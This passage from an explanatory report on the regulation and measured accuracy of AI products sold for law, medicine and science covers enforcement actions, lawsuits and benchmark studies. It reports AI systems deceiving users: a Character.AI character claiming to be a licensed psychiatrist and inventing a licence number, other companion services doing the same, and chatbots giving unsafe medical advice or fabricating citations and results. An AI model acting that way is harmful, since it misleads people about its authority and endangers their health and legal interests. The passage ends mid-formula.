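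The order became final on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm. It bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and it requires the company to keep that evidence and email eligible customers. Under the terms that the FTC published for comment, Workado must also describe its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim, so that buyers can judge it. Each breach of such an order could cost up to $53,088. Workado may still sell a detector that is right 53% of the time, as long as it does not claim higher accuracy.

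Texas challenged a similar claim by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software to summarise patients' records and draft clinical notes. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company claimed that its rate of "critical" hallucinations was below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones was below one in 100,000. These two limits are the same, so a hospital could not tell what either meant without definitions of "critical" and "severe".

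A rate that low is also very hard to measure. Suppose it refers to errors per note, and the true rate is exactly one in 100,000. The chance of checking 300,000 notes without finding a severe error would be

0.99999^300,000 ≈ 0.05

The company would therefore need to check 300,000 notes and find no such errors to be 95% confident that it met its own figure. If a clinician spent five minutes on each note, the review would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Pieces had announced that its software had produced 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough notes, but checking a summary against the patient's record takes much more work than producing one.

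The Texas attorney general considered the figures "likely inaccurate" and announced a settlement in September 2024. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must either clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. The five-year agreement also requires documentation for the company's customers. It sets no maximum error rate, just as the FTC's two orders set no minimum accuracy.

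Pieces denies wrongdoing and believes its error rate is accurate. The company said in a press release that the agreement was not a financial settlement, according to Healthcare Dive. It also said, in a statement quoted by Steve Alder in *The HIPAA Journal*, that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products and that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries. Without a common system, it is unfair to compare Pieces' figure with another company's. Hospitals also cannot interpret the figure without the company's definitions, which is a good reason to make the company publish them.

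The regulators in these cases set no minimum level of accuracy, and they had little choice. The deception laws they were enforcing let them compare a product with its seller's claims, but not decide how accurate a legal or medical product should be.

### Claiming to be licensed

Licensing law can forbid a claim of professional ability, however good the seller's evidence for it. American states let only licensed people practise professions such as medicine and law, and usually also forbid anyone else to present themselves as licensed, which lawyers call "holding out". Under these statutes, an unlicensed person who claims to be a doctor breaks the law even if all their advice is right, whereas negligence law would hold them to a doctor's standard and make them liable only if they fell short of it.

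States justify these rules by pointing out that patients and clients cannot easily judge a professional's work. An authority therefore checks the professional's training in advance. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) quotes an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court wrote that the state's lawyer-licensing law protected people from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

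A company cannot qualify as a doctor, and no state gives language models an ordinary medical licence. Lawyers therefore have to decide whether a company breaks professional licensing laws when its product does a professional's work, when the product claims to be licensed, or only when a human does one of those things.

### Pennsylvania and the psychiatrist called "Emilie"

Pennsylvania took this question to court on 1 May 2026, when it sued the company behind Character.AI. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) gives the state's account. An investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called "Emilie", described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had already interacted with this character about 45,500 times.

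The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if she could assess whether medication would help, she replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". She claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to hold a British medical registration. When he asked about Pennsylvania, she said she was licensed there too and gave the number of a medical licence that does not exist, PS306189.

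Pennsylvania alleges that Character.AI practises medicine unlawfully by letting a character present itself to the public as a licensed doctor. The state's Medical Practice Act covers people who claim to practise medicine or present themselves as authorised to do so, as well as those who treat patients. The Act also lets the state medical board seek an injunction without showing that anyone was injured.

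The company has a reasonable reply to part of this. A user wrote Emilie's description, and Character.AI has long told its users that the characters are fictional. People who choose to be "her patient" may enjoy the story without believing it. But the company's model made up the licence number. Emilie's creator had not supplied one, and the investigator had only asked whether she had a licence, as a worried patient might. A notice that characters are fictional is also less convincing once a character gives a number that looks checkable.

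Other companies have the same problem as Character.AI. White (2026), in *multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, tested other companion and role-playing services for the news organisation Spotlight PA. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. On some services, the reporter had to describe a doctor before the software would play one. Those results are weaker evidence of deception, because a person who has invented a doctor knows that the doctor is not real.

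Character.AI's bankruptcy has made the outcome of Pennsylvania's case less certain. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Two days later, Pennsylvania and many other states told the court that any sale would have to address outstanding safety and privacy issues. These included chatbots posing as doctors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a report on an AI news blog. The states reserved their right to object but did not formally oppose a sale.

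Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against an American company, but states can usually continue cases that enforce their safety laws, so Pennsylvania could still seek its injunction. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. WHP 580's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) described the company's original plan to sell some of its assets. In December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. The new owner would have to obey the Medical Practice Act even if the case against the old owner failed.

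### Laws written for AI

Some states have stopped relying on statutes written for human impostors. California's Assembly Bill 489, which took effect in January 2026, applies the state's existing limits on healthcare titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also bars an AI product's advertising and behaviour from implying that a licensed human is providing the care. A made-up licence number would break this law even if it came from the model rather than the marketing department, so a company could not use its origin as a defence.

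How the law applies to the name "AI doctor" is less clear. California also restricts who may use the title "doctor" in a way that suggests a medical licence. The seller could argue that users will understand from "AI" that no human doctor is involved, but a user might still think that the state had licensed the software.

The strictest rules concern mental health. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy, and its law specifically includes therapy through AI. Professionals may still use AI for support such as administration. Nevada forbids AI providers to claim that their systems can provide professional mental health care. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

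Representing that a chatbot can provide professional care breaks Nevada's rule, even if no one has used the chatbot yet. Illinois's rule would still apply to a company that stopped making such claims if its chatbot provided therapy. The Illinois approach is harder to evade, but officials must decide when a sympathetic conversation becomes therapy.

### Unlicensed practice by a general assistant

Private claimants have begun to argue that even a general assistant can practise a profession. Their cases are harder than Pennsylvania's because OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a lawyer or a doctor, so the claimants have to rely mainly on what it did.

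The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI over legal work that ChatGPT allegedly did for Nippon's opponent. As Kalish describes the allegations, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later asked her lawyer about reopening it. He told her that the release she had signed prevented this. She allegedly showed ChatGPT the correspondence and asked whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and, according to Nippon, used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 court filings, which contained one invented citation.

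Nippon alleges that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, helped Dela Torre abuse the legal process and broke an Illinois law against practicing law without a license. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, which was still pending in October 2026. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that "advances access to justice", and argues that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's claims require. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and is responsible for it.

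Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent in praising ChatGPT's legal work while denying that it gives legal advice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a form-filling program can also be useful without intending anything. But the lack of intent is a better answer to the claim about the settlement than to the claim about licensing, because a court deciding the licensing claim has to determine who, if anyone, did a lawyer's work. Nippon also did not rely on a separate Illinois law that bars corporations from practising law, though that law seems to fit OpenAI better. Another difficulty for Nippon is that licensing mainly protects clients from bad advice, and Nippon was never ChatGPT's client.

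In *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology* (1999), a federal judge in Texas held that a program called Quicken Family Lawyer practised law without a licence. The program chose and adapted legal documents based on the user's answers, which made the documents seem reliable, and the judge thought its disclaimer did not diminish this false impression. Texas lawmakers quickly changed the statute so that software does not count as practising law if it clearly and conspicuously states that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice, which means that a program's legality there can depend on its label.

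The medical suits involve physical harm. In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting help for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs that nearly killed him. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that the chatbot allegedly often combined its medical advice with spiritual guidance. Winters argues that ChatGPT went beyond giving information and practised medicine. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

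A second family sued OpenAI and Altman in California on 27 October. Their daughter, Bowen Wan, lived in Seattle and took lamotrigine for epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for stopping the drug and so effectively practised medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The complaint says she reduced her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero and later died. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegation that stopping the drug contributed to her death. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes another suit, which accuses OpenAI of breaking California law by advising a man on his mental health treatment.

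If the allegations are true, the epilepsy case is the clearer example of a doctor's work. A dose schedule for one named patient looks much like a prescription, whereas friends and relatives often tell each other that a symptom is probably nothing serious. The warfarin answer is somewhere between the two, because the man asked about his own tablets, but only for a yes or no about a painkiller sold in supermarkets.

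Licensing law depends on what a person does as well as on advertised purpose, so OpenAI's statement about what it intends is only a partial defence. The statement helps against an accusation of holding out, or claiming to be a professional, because a company that tells users to see a doctor is not claiming to be one. It does little against an accusation of practising, since a person who treats patients cannot avoid the law by calling the treatment "information".

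Even if a court agrees that OpenAI practised medicine, the claimants will still have to connect the missing licence to the injury. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor without a medical licence treated a woman who then became paralysed. New York's highest court held that the missing licence was not evidence of carelessness, because only poor treatment could have injured her. New York later changed this rule by statute, and a person who causes an injury by practising medicine without authority is now presumed negligent unless the evidence shows otherwise.

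That presumption would help the man on warfarin, who would otherwise have to find out how the company had tested its model. The suits against OpenAI are in California, which has a broader rule. Its courts presume negligence when a violation of a statute causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. OpenAI could answer, as the chiropractor did, that the lack of a licence did not cause the injury. The families could reply that licensing exists to stop untrained people from giving dangerous treatment.

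### The objection from free speech

Professional advice and a chatbot's answers both consist of words, and the US First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. It still allowed states to regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech, such as requiring surgeons to obtain patients' informed consent.

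The court went further in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged a Colorado law that bars therapists from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The justices ruled 8–1 in her favour, holding that the law, when applied to conversations alone, regulated speech and discriminated by viewpoint, because it let her support a client's identity but not help the client change it. The lower courts had to reconsider the law under a much stricter test.

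A company could use *Chiles* to argue that a state may not stop the company's model from discussing ibuprofen merely by calling the discussion medicine. The argument has some force, but the ruling still leaves states a lot of room to require licences. Chiles already had a licence and was not claiming a right to work without one. A law that stops every unlicensed person from providing therapy does not favour one view over another. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in a separate opinion that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise a different and harder question.

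Appeals courts had already reached different results on laws of that kind. In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), a retired Texas vet advised pet owners by email, although state law required him to examine an animal first. The court held that Texas was restricting his speech and had not justified doing so. In *Upsolve v. James* (2025), a charity wanted to train non-lawyers to advise New Yorkers facing debt claims. A lower court had blocked the state from enforcing its licensing law against the charity. The appeals court held that the lower court had applied too strict a test and sent the case back.

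These cases all involved human speakers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. Even if it isn't, users may have their own right to receive information, so the objection would remain.

The First Amendment objection is weakest where the claim is false, because the amendment does not protect fraud and gives little protection to misleading advertising. Pennsylvania should therefore be able to act against an invented licence number, and the FTC against the advertising of an untested "robot lawyer". A ban on telling patients anything about drug interactions would be much more vulnerable to the objection. A state can restrict a seller's use of the name "AI doctor" more easily than it can restrict the answers the product gives.

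### Permission with conditions in Utah

Utah has tried letting AI do part of a doctor's job under supervision. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax particular state rules for a company while it tests a product. Doctronic, which advertises a "personal & private AI Doctor", made such an agreement so that its AI could renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Politico reported in January 2026 that the programme covered about 190 common drugs and excluded riskier groups such as controlled substances. Human doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. Doctronic had also bought malpractice insurance for its AI.

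In October, Utah approved a second pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Under the conditions described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

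These conditions work somewhat like a junior doctor's training, in which supervision becomes lighter as the record grows. They also produce the evidence that DoNotPay lacked, because doctors compare the AI's decisions with their own. But 500 patients are not many. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such mistake among the first 500 would be

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

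The doctors would probably not catch the problem before their checks became less frequent. That risk is easier to accept for acne creams than for blood thinners, which may be why the state began with a narrow list. A state that wanted to cover riskier drugs could keep the same system but require many more reviewed cases before relaxing supervision.

A prescribing pilot also leaves out much of the advice that people want from an "AI doctor". The man with the sore back did not need a prescription for ibuprofen, so he could have taken it without going through any of Utah's checks. To protect him, the state would have to attach conditions to advice about medicines as well as to prescriptions, and the free speech objection is strongest against conditions on advice. Utah also cannot waive federal device law, so the FDA might still be able to treat the same software as an unauthorised device.

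## How models sold for science, law and medicine have failed

Regulators acted against DoNotPay and Pieces because they doubted the companies' evidence, and neither case established how often the product was wrong. Researchers have measured the errors of several other products sold for science, law or medicine, or users have found them within days of launch.

### A model for science

Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, in November 2022. The paper that introduced it, *Galactica* (2022), describes a model for "automatically organizing science", trained on a curated collection of scientific texts instead of uncurated text from the internet. It reports that the model scored 20.4% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, against 8.8% for Google's larger PaLM, which means Galactica still got about four in five wrong. Its public demo's website invited people to use it to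 summarise research, solve mathematics problems and write encyclopedia articles.

Users soon posted fluent articles on things that had never happened, such as a history of bears in space. They also found citations to papers that did not exist, some credited to real researchers. Nobody measured how often this happened, and some users were trying to make the model fail. Meta took the demo offline after three days but left the model available to researchers. The demo had warned that its output could be unreliable, but that warning is hard to reconcile with its invitation to write reference articles, which fail their purpose if they cite invented sources.

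The main change since Galactica is that many systems now look up papers before they answer. *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai et al., *Nature*, 2026) found that GPT-4o invented citations 78% to 90% of the time when it answered without searching. The paper's own system, OpenScholar, retrieves passages from a large database of papers, and its citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of searching than of how current models perform.

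Sakana AI, a Japanese company, presented its AI Scientist in 2024 as a system that could carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper. When Beel and colleagues tested it in 2025, 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors. Some of its papers contained made-up numerical results, and it described well-known techniques as new. The test was small and used the first version. A paper by a later version passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop that year.

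### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Sellers of legal research tools made bolder claims. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext wrote that its CoCounsel "does not make up facts". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and later bought Casetext, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these companies' tools in spring 2024 (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams, and 70 concerned a particular court or a recent change in the law. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false assumption that the tool should correct.

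The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no source, and as accurate if it was correct and properly supported.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
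| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, a general model that answered without a legal database, hallucinated more often than any of the legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly because it gave fewer complete answers. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

Many of the errors would be hard for a busy lawyer to notice. Westlaw's tool described a Supreme Court decision as holding the opposite of what the court had held. Lexis+ AI named a real case by another judge when asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. Magesh and colleagues point out that this citation was "hallucination-free" only in the narrow sense that the case exists. They found that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations. In those answers, the tool had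 often found a relevant document and misread it, so a better search would not have been enough to prevent the error.

### What the sellers said

LexisNexis told the trade website Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination than the Stanford study found. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), it also explained that "linked" means the user can click through to the source, and that it has not been able to validate a citation that has no link. A lawyer who had read only the words "100% hallucination-free" could easily have expected more. LexisNexis also uses the study to advertise Lexis+ AI, on a web page titled *Stanford study finds Lexis AI provides accurate responses*, as accurate more than three times as often as the Thomson Reuters product.

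Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used a product outside its intended purpose. The first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's practice guides, not court decisions. LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) added that the executive's "nearly zero" remark was about AI-Assisted Research, which the study had not yet tested. Both points were fair, but the company had turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, and it marketed the practice guides as a way for lawyers to find accurate answers in all major areas of law. It gave the researchers access after they published, and AI-Assisted Research then hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

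Thomson Reuters replied that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements. It thought the researchers had included types of question that its customers rarely ask. It also said that it warns lawyers of occasional inaccuracies on the product's home page and tells them to do additional research.

The two accuracy figures can both be right. For example, if the tool answered 95% of routine questions correctly but only 42% of questions like those in the study, it would be 90% accurate overall on a mix with a little over nine harder questions in every 100. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and say that their results do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. Difficult questions are a fair test of a promise of no hallucinations but a poor test of a promise of 90% accuracy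 on ordinary work. However, lawyers need a research tool most when the law is unsettled, so a seller that relies on a figure for routine questions should say so.

### Newer tests of legal tools

Those results are also out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that they do not cover Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, or the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released that August. The companies' claims have changed too. By the time the study came out, LexisNexis was saying it promised "not perfection" but only that its linked citations were hallucination-free. Thomson Reuters now advertises "Fiduciary-Grade AI", according to Ju's *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*. A fiduciary has a legal duty of loyalty to another person, as a lawyer does to a client, so the phrase suggests a comparison with professionals.

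LexisNexis and Westlaw sell tools that compare the law in all 50 American states. LexisNexis advertises that its tool does weeks of research in minutes, and Westlaw promises thorough findings from a single search. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested both tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. Lexis+ AI was right 64% of the time and Westlaw's tool 58%, compared with 50% for answering "yes" to every question.

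Westlaw's tool wrongly reported 596 legal provisions, for example by mistaking a law about deducting child support for one about deducting food stamp debts. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions that existed. It also changed its answer to 12 of 24 questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50. Omissions are harder for a lawyer to catch than false reports, because the tool's answer contains no provision to check.

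The researchers also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, and it scored 83%. When they checked its apparent mistakes, they found that many were correct. The answer key was an official list that government lawyers had spent six months compiling, and it lacked 135 provisions that STARA found. Correcting for these raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools, so it is fairer to compare their scores of 58% and 64% with STARA's original 83%. In a sample of three questions, only five of Westlaw's 47 apparent false reports turned out to be right, so correcting the key would probably not raise its score much.

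*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of invented citations did not fall steadily over eight generations of general-purpose ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The same paper describes an October 2026 ruling on court filings whose author had copied legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cautions that studies of legal AI measure different tasks, and that each tests particular tools at one moment. The 2024 and 2026 results for Westlaw and LexisNexis therefore do not show a reliable trend.

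### A chatbot for people with eating disorders

In spring 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was closing its telephone helpline but still offering Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Sharon Maxwell, who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried it in May. Tessa told her she could safely lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. That advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Maxwell posted screenshots, and the charity took Tessa offline within days.

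Researchers had originally written Tessa's answers in advance. In a randomised trial with about 700 women at risk of eating disorders, that version reduced participants' concern about weight and body shape. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, later added a generative AI feature, which the charity said it had not known about. The trial had therefore tested an earlier product with the same name and advertised purpose. A company can create the same mismatch by replacing the model behind an "AI doctor" and continuing to quote the old test results.

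The evidence of Tessa's failure comes from one user's conversations, and nobody has published an error rate. The case is also dated, because adding a language model to a scripted health chatbot was unusual in 2023, and now the model is often the whole product.

### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

Nordberg and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT Health, its separate health space, was meant to help people feel "more informed, prepared, and confident" about their health. OpenAI included a disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment, but it also said the developers had worked on how urgently the product should encourage people to see a clinician, which is triage (sorting patients by urgency).

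For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 descriptions of patients and gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. Each time, it had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had already decided on the right answers.

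ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to descriptions of true emergencies. The four descriptions covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one answer, the model correctly noted that rising carbon dioxide was an early sign that the patient was not breathing well, but then gave reasons not to worry about it.

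The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. Pooling the responses to all the emergencies gives an error rate of 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither figure measures a real user's chance of getting bad advice in an emergency, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to the product.

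ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a suicide crisis line. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the danger.

OpenAI welcomed independent research but replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model. The first point has some support. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) objects that the original test made the model pick a letter and told it not to ask questions. In their version of the asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer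 freely.

Free-text answers did not always score better, however. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original study's four emergency descriptions on six general models, 17% of answers were not urgent enough with the original instructions, compared with 50% with free text. All the free-text answers counted as errors recommended seeing a doctor the same day instead of going to the emergency department. More than half of the free-text answers also told the patient to go sooner if certain signs appeared, which a four-point scale cannot record. The researchers did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so their results cannot show how it would have done with free text. The results do show that a company could choose a test format that makes its product look much safer, and that a critic could choose one that makes it look much less safe.

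### When the user is part of the test

Even a model that answers well may not help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

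The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone on the full scenarios. Participants who used the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for participants using them. Participants often left out important details and sometimes did not follow good advice.

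All three models are now old, and a newer one may be better at asking for missing facts. But the trial shows that models can do much worse in real use than on a test with complete questions. Even if a score of 94.9% is accurate, the man with the sore back can't learn much from it about his own chance of getting the right answer, because he may not know to mention warfarin.

The same result also complicates the case against the seller, because part of the failure is the man's if he never mentions warfarin. Under label B, a doctor would be more likely to mention it. But a seller who invites the public to use a medical product should expect incomplete questions, and can test for them with members of the public, as Bean and colleagues did.

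### Does the label predict accuracy?

A product sold for a particular field is not always more accurate than a general one, though buyers may reasonably assume it is. The best evidence of this in law is *VLAIR* (2025), a comparison by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Six law firms helped write 200 research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had produced them. Three legal products averaged 80% accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher for citing relevant and valid sources.

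All four products scored higher overall than a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI. The lawyers scored lower partly because they wrote shorter answers, which could miss points the marking scheme required.

In medicine, the comparisons conflict. Wu and colleagues found that the clinical tools they tested made fewer severe errors than the general models. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, a December 2025 study by Vishwanath and colleagues, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two widely used products for doctors, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 test items. The general models did better, and GPT-5 did best.

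The choice of test may explain much of the difference. Wu and colleagues scored the harm that each recommendation could do. About half of the later study's material came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that also rewards complete and well-explained answers. A clinical tool that gives a short answer with a citation could lose marks there and still be the safer choice for a doctor.

ChatGPT Health can be compared more directly with general models, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original descriptions and instructions on them. On the 60 basic descriptions, ChatGPT Health had chosen an acceptable level of urgency 80% of the time, and the six general models averaged 82%. The two teams ran their tests separately, so the two-point gap means little, but there is no sign that the health product was better.

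| Comparison | Sold for the field | General alternative | Interests to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research, Vals AI | 80% | 80% (ChatGPT) | Vals AI has at least one participating company as a customer |
| Fifty-state surveys, Afane and colleagues | 58% and 64% | At least 66% (a general model with retrieval) | Some of the researchers built STARA, the best-scoring tool |
| Medical urgency, Fraile Navarro and colleagues | 80% (ChatGPT Health) | 82% (average of six models) | The researchers set out to question the original study |

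OpenAI's finding that its product for clinicians outperforms doctors needs more caution than any of these, because the company chose the test and sells the product.

General models still miss some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk questions about breathing problems, and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 psychiatric emergencies that a chatbot rated as less urgent than they were, each time with high reported confidence.

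A buyer can therefore learn something about a product's sources from its label, such as whether it searches a legal database, but the label is a poor guide to whether the answers are right. Products with the same label also differ widely, as the gap between STARA and the commercial survey tools shows. Someone who pays extra for an "AI lawyer" or an "AI doctor" may be getting an advantage, but only testing the product on the task in question can show whether they are.

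### Failures that make the news and results that stay private

People hear about errors more often than about correct answers. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI without errors. The increase could mean that the tools are getting worse, but it could equally mean that more people use them or that judges now check more carefully. According to Afane and colleagues, most of the incidents reported by early 2026 came from general chatbots, not commercial legal tools. But far more people use general chatbots, so this cannot show which kind is safer.

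The tracker also misses errors that nobody noticed. An opposing lawyer can discover an invented case by searching for it, but may not notice a wrong summary of a real one. In medicine, a patient whose asthma improved on its own would never learn that the advice to wait had been wrong.

Published tests can also be biased in the sellers' favour. Vals AI let companies withdraw their products before it released the results. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major seller took part and then did not want its results made public. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. The 80% average for legal products therefore covers three smaller companies that were willing to publish, and the products that dropped out may have done worse.

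A few failures can disprove an absolute claim and also show that a type of error was foreseeable. A company that launches a health chatbot now therefore cannot plausibly say that nobody expected it to overlook an emergency. Measuring how often a product fails in ordinary use would require grading a random sample of real questions and answers, and Magesh and colleagues observe that only the sellers know what their customers ask. A seller who disputes an independent result could let outside experts grade such a sample, with the customers' details removed.

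## How accurate to be and when to decline to answer

Even a seller that knew its model's exact error rate would have to decide whether that rate was good enough and which questions the model should decline to answer. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires only an appropriate level of accuracy, which a simple scoring rule can turn into a number.

### A threshold for answering

Give the model one point for a right answer, take away c points for a wrong one, and give it nothing for declining. The value of c is the number of right answers needed to make up for one error. If an answer has a probability p of being right, it earns on average

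p − c(1 − p)

Declining earns zero, so the model should answer only if this average is positive, which means

p > c / (1 + c)

If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, c is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The threshold rises to 90% when c is 9 and to 99% when c is 99. A c of 1 might be appropriate for a wrong film release date, but c should be much higher for a wrong answer about warfarin.

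Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject a case instead of classifying it. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system should abstain when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the loss from abstaining. The Hand formula in negligence law makes a similar comparison, but for a precaution as a whole rather than for each answer.

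Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the test question. For example, the question could instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses three points, a right answer earns one and "I don't know" earns nothing. Some school and university entrance exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers in this way. This scoring gives a developer who tunes a model for high scores a reason to train it to decline when its confidence is too low.

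### When silence does harm

So far, the rule treats declining as harmless. But someone who has no doctor and gets no answer may be worse off than if they had never opened the app. Let a be the harm of getting no answer, in the same units as c. Declining now scores −a, so the model should answer if

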